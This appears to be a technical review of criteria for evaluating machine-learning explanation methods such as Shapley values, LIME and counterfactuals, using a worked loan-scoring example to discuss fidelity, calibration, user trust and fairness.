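# Criteria for evaluating explanation methods: the model, the method and the user

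## Explanation methods and the three levels at which they are judged

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a machine-learning model, or a model together with one input, and returns an account of what the model does in terms a person can follow. The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because people cannot tell why many of the most accurate models make a given decision by inspecting them. A deep neural network, for example, has millions of learned parameters, and nothing indicates what each one means. People who need reasons can either insist on a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, or keep the opaque model and run a second procedure on it after training. The output of that second procedure is called a post-hoc explanation.

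A post-hoc explanation simplifies the model, so it can be wrong about the model. An explanation can describe a bad model accurately or a good one misleadingly, and a reader may find either convincing. Evaluation therefore has three subjects: the model, the method with its output, and the effect on the reader. Researchers have proposed many standards for all three but have been slow to apply them. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three supported its method with only a few illustrative examples, and one in five tested it on users. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites another review, of 381 papers, in which only 5% focused on evaluating methods in any depth.

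### The forms an explanation can take

Take a bank that scores loan applicants for risk with this model:

*risk score = 0.1 + 0.5 × max(late payments at this bank, late payments in the credit file) + 0.3 × high debt*

Each of the three features is 0 or 1, and a higher score means a riskier applicant. The formula uses the larger of the two late-payment features, so one late-payment mark adds 0.5 and a second adds nothing. A late payment at the bank usually appears in the credit file too, so the bank has some reason not to count it twice. An applicant with all three features at 1 scores 0.9. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. A formula this short needs no post-hoc explanation, but it is a good test case because anyone can check an explanation of it by hand.

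Feature attribution, the most common form of explanation in the papers that Nauta and colleagues collected, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches off random subsets of an input's features and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the average change in output when that feature is added to a baseline input, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

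In the loan model, the baseline is an applicant with all three features at 0, who scores 0.1. High debt raises the score by 0.3 in every order. Late payments at this bank raise it by 0.5 if they come before the late payments in the credit file and by nothing if they come after. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the average is 0.25. The credit-file feature gets 0.25 by the same reasoning. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the baseline's 0.1 and the applicant's 0.9.

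Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this last property local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have local accuracy, give absent features a value of zero, and never lower a feature's value when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. LIME does not guarantee all three properties, and its usual settings do not reproduce the Shapley values. On the loan model, a version of LIME whose weights fall off steeply with distance would give both late-payment features a value near zero, because removing either one alone leaves the model's output for this applicant at 0.9.

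A surrogate is a readable model, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, that imitates the opaque one, either on all inputs or only near one input. LIME's linear model is a local surrogate whose weights also serve as an attribution. In the bank example, the single rule "refuse the applicant if either late-payment feature is 1" matches the model's decision for all eight possible applicants.

High debt does not appear in that rule, though it has the largest Shapley value of the three. Both explanations are correct, because the Shapley values divide up the score, while the rule describes the decision the bank bases on the score, and debt never changes that decision. An applicant who saw only the attribution might sensibly pay down the debt first, and the bank would refuse them again, with a score of 0.6.

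A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would change the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation would have told the applicant above that a clean record in both places would lower the score to 0.4 and lead the bank to accept the application. Cleaning up only one of the two records would not change the decision. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that would alter the output, but they add that it is not always the most helpful one, since a person may be unable to change the feature in question, and that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than one.

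Explanations by example use cases instead of features. They may show a typical member of a class, the nearest neighbours of the input, or the training cases that influenced the model most. The bank, for example, might put the applicant's file beside those of earlier borrowers with the same three marks. Free-text explanations give the reason in ordinary sentences, which a model writes with its answer or afterwards.

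### The eleven criteria of the 2022 meta-survey

By the early 2020s, several disciplines had developed their own criteria for judging such explanations, often with different names for the same idea. To find out which criteria could help compare explanation methods, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed existing surveys in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*. They searched several databases for the keywords "explanation method" and "trust" and found 250 articles. From the abstracts, they discarded 214 that did not deal with evaluating explanations, and then 27 that were not surveys, which left nine. They found three more surveys in the reference lists of those nine and another three among articles that cited them. The fifteen surveys draw on between 739 and 2,750 papers, depending on how many papers the surveys have in common.

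They searched each survey for every criterion's definition, its use, and any threshold for an acceptable result. They merged criteria that shared a definition and kept the best-established name. They then sorted the merged groups by what each one measures and by whether the measurement comes from a machine or a person. They dropped some criteria, including curiosity and expectation, because nobody had described how to measure them. Eleven criteria remained, at three levels: the model, the explanation and the user.

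| Level | Criterion (other names merged into it) | What it measures | Works cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Performance (accuracy, certainty, confidence) | How correct the model's predictions are | 11 |
| Model | Fairness (bias) | Whether predictions avoid open or implicit discrimination against protected groups | 9 |
| Model | Privacy | Whether sensitive information in the model stays protected | 4 |
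| Model | Reliability (robustness) | How much small changes in the input change the prediction | 4 |
| Method | Fidelity (faithfulness, description accuracy) | How accurately the explanation describes the model | 7 |
| Method | Identity (stability) | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | 1 |
| Method | Separability (consistency) | Whether different inputs get different explanations | 1 |
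| Method | Novelty | Whether the input lies close to the training data | 1 |
| Method | Representativeness | How many inputs an explanation covers | 1 |
| User | Appropriate trust (calibrated trust, reliance) | How well the user tells correct predictions from wrong ones, and acts on it | 12 |
| User | Explanation satisfaction (comprehensibility, explanation goodness) | How far users feel they understand the system, the explanations and the interface | 10 |

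The last column counts the works that Löfström and colleagues list beside each criterion, including two that are not among the fifteen surveys. The counts vary widely. All the method-level criteria except fidelity (identity, separability, novelty and representativeness) come from a single 2019 survey by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso.

Löfström and colleagues report that more than half of the surveys consider four of the criteria necessary: performance, fidelity, appropriate trust and explanation satisfaction. They recommend these four to anyone who wants comparable results, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) repeats the recommendation. The counts do not clearly separate these four from the other criteria. The table of criteria lists nine works for fairness and seven for fidelity, and Löfström and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion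 gets more mentions when more terms are grouped under it. Fidelity still belongs on the short list because it is the only one of the four that applies to the explanation itself.

The levels also affect one another. Löfström and colleagues use the user's mental model, meaning a person's working idea of how the system behaves, to group subjective reactions that are hard to measure individually. Its measurable outcome is appropriate trust, and in the ideal case the user identifies every correct prediction and every wrong one. Appropriate trust also matters at the level of the model, because what users do with predictions affects how well the whole system performs. Suppose the bank's loan officers learn to spot applicants whom the model has scored wrongly, and overrule it. The bank then makes better decisions than the model would alone, even though the model hasn't changed. If the explanations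 only make the officers more confident, they let the model's errors through. Their trust has then risen but their appropriate trust has not. Löfström and colleagues therefore prefer appropriate trust as a measure, since complete trust suits only a model that is never wrong.

They found no threshold in any of the fifteen surveys. A researcher can therefore show that one method produces more appropriate trust than another without knowing whether either produces enough. Three years later, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework with four criteria for the explanation features of AI devices, still set no acceptance threshold and left it to others to add one.

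### Other ways of sorting the criteria

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort tests by who takes part and what the participants have to do, but they do not fix a list of criteria. Their paper is one of the fifteen in the meta-survey.

In an application-grounded test, real users do their real work. For example, loan officers would decide on actual applications with and without the explanation, and the researcher would count the errors they catch. Such a test is expensive but gives the strongest evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim want it to include a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simpler exercise that keeps the gist of the task. They choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input,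 or say what would have to change for the output to change. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and uses a formula, such as one based on the explanation's length, as a proxy for quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think functionally-grounded tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used. Researchers have largely used such tests without this validation. Computational scores dominate the literature, and according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the field optimises for them on the unstated assumption that they track human understanding, a link that no controlled experiment had tested at varying levels of correctness.

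Knowing who sits the test does not settle which quality it should measure. Nauta and colleagues answer with twelve properties, whose names all begin with "Co". Six concern the content of an explanation:

- correctness: it contains nothing false about the model
- completeness: it covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible
- consistency: identical inputs get identical explanations
- continuity: similar inputs get similar explanations
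- contrastivity: it helps to answer why this output occurred and another did not
- covariate complexity: how complex its features and their interactions are, with concepts people understand as the aim

Three more criteria concern presentation: compactness (size), composition (format and organisation) and confidence (whether the explanation includes accurate information about probability). The last three relate the explanation to a user. Context is how relevant the explanation is to the user's needs, coherence is how well it agrees with what the user already believes, and controllability is how much the user can influence it. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on explaining time series classifiers, still draws its tests from this scheme.

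The user group in this scheme consists of context, coherence and controllability, which are qualities of an explanation in relation to a reader. None of the twelve qualities covers whether the reader goes on to make better decisions, and none concerns the model. Nauta and colleagues exclude measures of the model's predictions and put fairness and privacy out of scope.

The largest catalogue of measures appeared in January 2026. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. Many of the 400-odd metrics in them were near-duplicates, so they merged them into 41 groups. They sorted the groups by the form of explanation each one suits, by how far it interferes with the model or the data, and by which of seven desiderata, or desired qualities, it measures:

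- parsimony: the explanation is concise
- plausibility: it fits human expectations
- coverage: the method can explain every input or output
- fidelity: it reflects the model's true reasoning
- continuity: similar cases get similar explanations
- consistency: repeated runs give the same explanation
- efficiency: the method runs fast and works on many models

The interference scale has five steps. Metrics at the lowest step need only the explanation and the raw input, while those at the highest need a dataset or model for which the right explanation is known in advance.

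The catalogue covers some criteria and types of explanation far more than others, which reflects the field's priorities. Dembinsky and colleagues count 18 groups that measure fidelity directly and three that do so in part, but only one that measures efficiency. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions, but they found only two that had been used in published work on free text. Few of the metrics have a clear threshold, so the gap that Löfström and colleagues reported remains. All the tests in the catalogue are functionally grounded, and it again leaves out accuracy and fairness because they assess the model, not the explanation.

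These schemes define some terms differently, and "consistency" varies the most. Nauta and colleagues use it to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations. In the meta-survey, that property is called identity, and "consistency" is another name for separability, which concerns different inputs. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for their rule that a feature's value never falls when its contribution grows.

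### What the three levels separate, and where they blur

Evaluating the model as well as the explanation method helps locate faults, as an early experiment with LIME illustrates. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who judged the explanation by whether it looked sensible would have rejected it, although the fault lay in the data and the classifier. The usual model-level check, held-out accuracy, had not revealed the fault either.

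Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point with heat maps of a bird photograph. The model's logic may be valid or flawed, and the explanation may be faithful or unfaithful, which makes four combinations. Someone who judges by whether the heat map looks right reaches the correct conclusion in only one of them. A fidelity test helps narrow down which combination applies by checking the explanation against the model. It cannot show that the model is good. To judge that, the bank or anyone else needs the model-level criteria that both catalogues omit.

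The evidence for judging the method and the user separately is more recent, and it indicates that a good score at either level is a poor guide to the other. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared common metrics for several versions of Shapley values with 3,735 recorded interactions between people and an AI system, and the metrics did not match how people's decisions turned out. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that most explanations, whatever their quality or correctness, raise users' satisfaction, so a survey that compares a new method with no explanation at all proves very little.

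The levels overlap more than the table suggests, and bias is the clearest example. Löfström and colleagues list bias under the model, as the opposite of fairness, but their discussion of the user also includes bias detection, which a person achieves when explanations help them notice a pattern in the model's errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) restates the scheme with four user criteria, including bias detection and plain trust, and three model criteria, leaving out privacy. Listing bias at both levels does little harm as long as the tests stay separate. The bank can use scores and repayment records, without any explanations, to check whether the loan model treats two groups of applicants differently, but it has to test its loan officers to find out whether they would notice.

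Novelty also fits poorly among the criteria. It concerns whether an input resembles the training data, and Dembinsky and colleagues leave it out of their desiderata because it is not a quality of the explanation. Reliability overlaps with performance, since some surveys use the word for the model's confidence in a prediction and others for its steadiness under small changes. None of the eleven criteria covers the length of an explanation or the time it takes to compute, so anyone who uses them has to add both. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 works that propose a measure of size and 34 that propose a measure of running time.

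## Accuracy and calibration of the model being explained

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a model leaves open whether the model is right about the world. Suppose the bank reads its risk score as the probability that a borrower will default, while its repayment records follow a different formula:

*true default rate = 0.1 + 0.1 × max(late payments at this bank, late payments in the credit file) + 0.7 × high debt*

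The model's scores match the records for applicants with no marks (0.1) and with all three (0.9), but not for those in between. An applicant whose only mark is high debt scores 0.4, so the bank lends to them, although 80% of such borrowers default. An applicant with late payments and no high debt scores 0.6, so the bank refuses them, although only 20% of such borrowers default.

For the applicant with all three marks, the Shapley values worked out earlier are 0.25 for each late-payment feature and 0.3 for high debt. These values describe the model exactly, but the same calculation on the true formula gives 0.05 for each late-payment feature and 0.7 for high debt. An economist who took the model's attribution as a finding about borrowers would wrongly conclude that late payments, with a combined value of 0.5, matter more than debt. A developer looking for errors needs the model's attribution,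 because comparing it with the repayment records shows that the model underrates debt, an error that an explanation closer to the truth about borrowers would hide.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that calculating Shapley values already involves a choice between these aims. To work out what a missing feature contributed, the method has to fill in replacement values. It can draw them without regard to the features it still knows (the interventional approach), or draw values that usually accompany those features (the observational approach). If the bank's own records contain a late payment, the observational approach will usually fill in a late payment in the credit file too. This spreads importance across correlated features, even ones the model never uses. When Chen and colleagues trained a linear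 model of five-year mortality without body mass index, the observational Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance.

Chen and colleagues compared interventional and observational attributions on two tasks. For loans, they trained a model on data from the lender LendingClub, then reset hypothetical applicants' features to the average one at a time, in the order each attribution ranked them. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For biology, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on the application. Observational values are still computed from the trained model, though, so they would not correct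 an error like the bank's.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and an accurate explanation of it are not enough to give us knowledge of how the world works. One of their cases comes from DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps of the important regions highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The maps were correct, because swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The heat maps helped to expose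 the fault, but only to people who knew that a marker is not a symptom, since the maps did not distinguish the markers from cloudy patches in the lungs.

More testing does not always catch such a fault. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table at every hospital the researchers can reach. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs will then make the same predictions. To tell them apart, researchers need to deliberately arrange a case, such as a ward that images everyone in one position, and doing so requires outside knowledge of the disease. Oh and Jin accept that an accurate model justifies belief in its predictions, but they object to claims about causes and mechanisms.

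### How accuracy affects what SHAP and LIME reveal about the data

Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the data, an inference that Oh and Jin reject. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used LIME or SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values. They judged that 42.5% of the papers made this inference. In leading journals the share was 16.1%.

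To measure how often this goes wrong, they simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from formulas they knew. The datasets cover every combination of three levels of four settings: the number of features, the correlation between one pair of features, the number of squared terms and the number of interactions. They trained models on the data, explained them, and compared the explanations with the true formula in two ways.

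- **Direction.** They raised or lowered one feature in one case and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. For LIME they used the sign of the feature's coefficient. The score is the share of agreements, and guessing would earn about 0.5.
- **Strength.** They ranked the features by average absolute attribution, once for the trained model and once for the true formula. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means the same order.

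Both tests are lenient. The strength score ignores size. In the loan example, debt ranks first under both the model and the true formula, so a rank correlation would not show that the model gives debt less than half its proper weight.

Although average scores were high, the worst SHAP strength scores and the worst LIME direction scores fell to about 0.5, which for direction is no better than chance. To isolate the effect of accuracy, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the model settings until they had three models per dataset in each of four accuracy bands, from 70–75% to 85–90%. Each increase of five percentage points in accuracy raised SHAP's direction score by 0.104 on average, about a fifth of the difference between chance and a perfect score.

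They conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for explanations to match the data. The experiments support "not sufficient" well, because explanations of even the best models sometimes failed to match the data, and equally accurate models can rank features differently. "Necessary" is harder to accept in general. In their demonstration on simulated app downloads, a model reached only 72% accuracy, which they attribute largely to random noise in the outcomes. With a different noise setting, the same procedure reached at least 98%. A model can therefore learn everything predictable about a noisy process and still have low accuracy. In the 81 datasets the noise was small and constant, so low accuracy there meant a poor fit. The figure of 0.104 applies to models that are less accurate than their data allow. The highest accuracy the data allow is a better standard than 100%.

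Of the data's properties, correlation between features did the most harm. At the strongest setting, one feature is an exact copy of another, so no amount of data can show which of the two drives the outcome. The bank would face the same problem if its own records and the credit file always agreed.

In an earlier experiment on real data, *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) lowered accuracy on 25 datasets by training on ever smaller samples, and repeated the training 200 times on resampled data. As accuracy rose, the feature rankings agreed more with one another, and the most common top three features appeared more often. Without a known formula, however, the frequency of the most common ranking gives only an upper limit on the chance of finding the right one, because a model that made the same mistake every time would still score perfectly. More recently, *Assessing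 Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) used a synthetic dataset to score LIME and SHAP separately against the data and against the trained model.

### Calibration

Accuracy is the share of a model's decisions that are right. Many explanation methods use the probabilities behind those decisions, which can be wrong even when the decisions are right. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns a probability *p*, the outcome occurs in a share *p*. If the bank's model gives 100 applicants a default probability of 0.9, about 90 of them should default. If only 70 do, the model is overconfident, although the bank would refuse all 100 either way. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, because a model that assigned every applicant the overall default rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between applicants.

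Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measure miscalibration with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a group of cases to which the model assigns probability *p*, and in which the outcome occurs with frequency *q*, the error is

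*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The calibration error is the average over all groups. For the 100 applicants, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7, so the error is 0.15. When *p* and *q* are equal, the error is zero.

Calibration matters for explanations because Shapley values and LIME both require the model's output when some features are absent. Most models cannot process an incomplete input, so these methods replace each removed feature with a baseline value, such as the feature's average or a black pixel. The resulting input is often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Examples include a photograph with half its pixels blacked out and a borrower with a combination of records that no real borrower has. The model still returns a probability for such an input, but its training did not ensure that this probability would be sensible.

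### What miscalibration does to a feature's importance

To show how the damage spreads, Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of features *S*. They start from the model's average loss when every feature is removed and subtract its average loss when only the features in *S* are present. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. They prove that

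*predictive power of S = baseline bias + information − calibration error.*

The equation follows from splitting each loss into its parts. Any forecaster's loss is the uncertainty in the outcome, minus the information in the forecasts about that outcome, plus a penalty for miscalibration. With every feature removed, the forecast is the same for everyone and contains no such information, so its loss is the uncertainty plus a penalty for getting the overall rate wrong, called the baseline bias. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the uncertainty and leaves the three terms.

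In the loan example, suppose half the borrowers have high debt, half have late payments, and the two are unrelated. Half of all borrowers then default. Removing a feature sets it to 0, so the model gives everyone a score of 0.1 when all features are removed.

With debt restored, indebted borrowers score 0.4 and the rest score 0.1, while 85% of indebted borrowers and 15% of the rest actually default. With late payments restored instead, borrowers with late payments score 0.6 and the rest score 0.1, while 55% and 45% default.

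| Features present | Baseline bias | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Both late-payment features | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Late payments carry almost no information about who defaults, yet they seem to have more than half the predictive power of debt. Restoring them raises many scores from a baseline that was far too low, which inflates the measured predictive power of late payments. If the model were perfectly calibrated on every altered input, the bias and the calibration error would both be zero, leaving 0.27 for debt and 0.01 for late payments.

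### Recalibrating the model on altered inputs

Developers usually correct miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw score for each class by the same number, the temperature, before the scores are converted to probabilities. With two classes, a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out data.

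Those data are ordinary, unaltered inputs, and a temperature that suits them may not suit inputs with half their features missing. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) found that ordinary calibration changes heat maps and can improve them, but Decker and colleagues argue that ordinary calibration is not enough. Their method, ReCalX, sorts altered inputs into bins by the share of features removed and fits a separate temperature for each bin. In the main experiments, they used 200 validation examples, with ten altered copies of each per bin. When an explanation method queries the model, ReCalX applies the temperature for the altered input's bin.

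The table gives the largest calibration error across all levels of feature removal. In the Credit and Electricity rows, removed features are replaced with their averages. In the ImageNet rows, which use photographs, removed pixels are replaced with zeros.

| Data and model | No recalibration | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, basic neural network | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
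| Credit, ResNet | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |
| Electricity, basic neural network | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |

For scale, a model that assigns a probability of 99% to events that happen 79% of the time has an error of 0.46, and one that assigns 90% to the same events has an error of 0.05. Ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest error in seven of the eight comparisons on tabular data. ReCalX reduced it in all eight, though by only 6.9% on the Credit dataset with the ResNet.

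Recalibrating the model also changed which features ranked as most important. Decker and colleagues removed the top-ranked features, retrained the model and measured how much its loss rose. On the Electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% when the ranking came from the recalibrated model and by 24% when it came from the original. Because the test retrains the model, it favours features that are informative about the outcome, whether or not the original model relied on them.

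Explanations also became more stable after recalibration. In a test on 200 ImageNet photographs, small changes to the image altered the explanation less for all four classifiers and all three explanation methods. For LIME on the vision transformer, the average sensitivity score fell from 1.50 to 1.16. In one case, though, the worst-case score fell only from 0.777 to 0.776.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compared Shapley values with maps of where people look for evidence in a photograph. For one classifier, recalibration raised the correlation between the two from 0.16 to 0.24. This made the explanations more plausible, but it is not evidence of their fidelity to the model.

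Poor calibration does not always change how an explanation ranks features. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) trained a model on a credit dataset after adding synthetic examples of the rarer class, a common technique. This distorted the model's probabilities but hardly changed the SHAP ranking of features (rank correlation 0.96). The study used one dataset, and the distortion came from the training data rather than from removing features, so the result does not contradict the ReCalX results. It does mean that a calibration error on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that an explanation is wrong.

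### The bound for a single explanation

The decomposition concerns a feature's importance across a whole dataset. An applicant wants to know about one decision, and calibration is a property of groups, so nobody can check it for one person. Decker and colleagues offer a bound instead. Take the attributions the model actually yields and those it would yield if it were perfectly calibrated on all altered inputs, and average the squared difference over the features. With probability at least 1 − δ, this average is no more than

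2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ)).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the second term of the bound alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them is at most 4. The bound therefore rules out no explanation, however good the calibration. For the basic network on Credit, recalibration lowers the bound from 5.8 to 5.0, which is still above 4. The second term drops below 4 only at confidence levels under about 86%, and it does not shrink with more data. The theorem thus gives no reason to expect recalibration to improve a given applicant's explanation, and the support for ReCalX comes from the decomposition and the experiments.

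### Whether recalibration changes the model

Decker and colleagues anticipate the objection that ReCalX explains a different model from the one the user wants explained, so they require recalibration to preserve information. For each set of removed features, the adjusted outputs must contain exactly as much information about the true outcome as the original outputs did. Temperature scaling meets this requirement because it keeps the ranking of the outputs. The most probable class stays the same, so the model's predictions do not change.

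The reply holds for the predictions but not for the attributions, which depend on the size of the outputs as well as their order. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that the same model gets different Shapley values depending on whether one explains its log-odds, its probability or its yes-or-no decision, although all three put applicants in a compatible order. ReCalX also uses different temperatures for different amounts of removal. Suppose a model gives an intact input a probability of 0.90 and gives 0.92 once a certain feature is removed, so the feature was lowering the output slightly. If the temperature is 1 for intact inputs and 2 for altered ones, the 0.92 becomes 0.77, and the same feature now seems to raise the output by 0.13, even though each output has kept its ranking of the classes.

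Whether the recalibrated figure is a correction depends on the question being asked. It may well be better for a researcher who wants to know which features carry information about default, since the original 0.92 came from a kind of input the model was never trained on. An applicant or auditor who wants to know how the bank's model behaves needs the original outputs, even if they are miscalibrated. Deploying the recalibrated model would only partly reconcile these two needs, because the temperatures for heavily altered inputs take effect only when someone computes an explanation.

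## Fairness, privacy and robustness of the model being explained

A model can be accurate and well calibrated across all borrowers and still treat one group worse than another. It can also expose facts about the people in its training data, or change its decision when an applicant's income changes by a few pounds. The criteria of fairness, privacy and robustness cover these faults, each of which also affects the explanations people get.

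### Two group measures of fairness

Statistical parity requires equal approval rates. Equalized odds requires equal error rates, so the model must approve the same share of future repayers in each group, and the same share of future defaulters. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the two conditions as

- P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)
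- P(approved | group A, outcome) = P(approved | group B, outcome), for both outcomes.

Suppose the bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 2 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Approved overall | 74% | 50% |

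The error rates are equal, but the approval rates are 24 points apart. The bank could close that gap by approving 24 more people in group B, but it has refused only five people in that group who would repay, so at least 19 of the 24 would default.

No useful model can give both groups the same error rates and the same approval rate when 80% of one group and 50% of the other would repay. If the model approves a share *T* of repayers and a share *F* of defaulters in both groups, the approval rates are 0.8*T* + 0.2*F* and 0.5*T* + 0.5*F*. These are equal only when *T* = *F*, which means the model does not distinguish repayers from defaulters. The bank therefore has to decide whether it owes its applicants equal error rates or equal approval rates.

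The bank can easily compute approval rates, but error rates are harder because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Neither measure covers what Popoola and Sheppard call procedural bias. In their example, two applicants differ only in their group and both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. An explanation might reveal this difference. But a developer can build a model whose explanations hide its use of a protected feature, so an explanation that looks fair does not prove that the model is fair.

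### Whether explanations help people notice bias

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) compared four types of explanation in an early experiment with more than 160 online workers. Participants considered some types inherently less fair, while other types made them more confident that the system was fair. The results also suggested that one type may be best for exposing a fault in the whole model and another for exposing unequal treatment in a single case.

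More detail can make bias harder to notice. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people eight bar exam candidates and a model's prediction for each. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its predictions were correct for 93.7% of candidates, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been correct for 94.8%.

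One group of participants saw the candidate's profile, the forecast and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar past candidates. The extra details were accurate but irrelevant to fairness. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others. In the first group, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two. Nobody worked out exactly which features the model used. No group saw a feature attribution, which would have put all the weight on race and gender, so the experiment does not show that a relevant explanation would also have failed.

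Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested explanations designed to reveal bias. They asked 48 people to decide parole cases alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The charts contained simulated data. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates was 26.6 points alone, 16.7 with the recommendation and 11.1 with the recommendation and chart. The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

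A simpler explanation is the number of cases. Participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and a gap calculated from fewer cases tends to be larger by chance. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about the average in the study, would show average gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the number of cases. But the observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are weak evidence that the chart helped.

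### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Even when a model treats groups equally, its explanations may describe it less accurately for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures this with surrogate models. Its main measure of fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same decision. The fidelity gap is the average fidelity for everyone minus the fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity.

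They tested four explanation methods on four datasets. The largest gap, 21.4 points, came from LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, with students divided into five racial groups. For a network that predicted who earns more than $50,000, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its fidelity for the worse-served sex was only 6.9 points below average. Given these two figures, the worse-served sex must have made up about two-thirds of the data, so the group with the poorer explanations need not be a minority.

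SHAP had no gap between groups when it used all the features, because its attributions add up to the model's output for every person, a property called local accuracy. This does not mean that each attribution is equally good for every group. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to fewer features, as developers often do to keep it readable.

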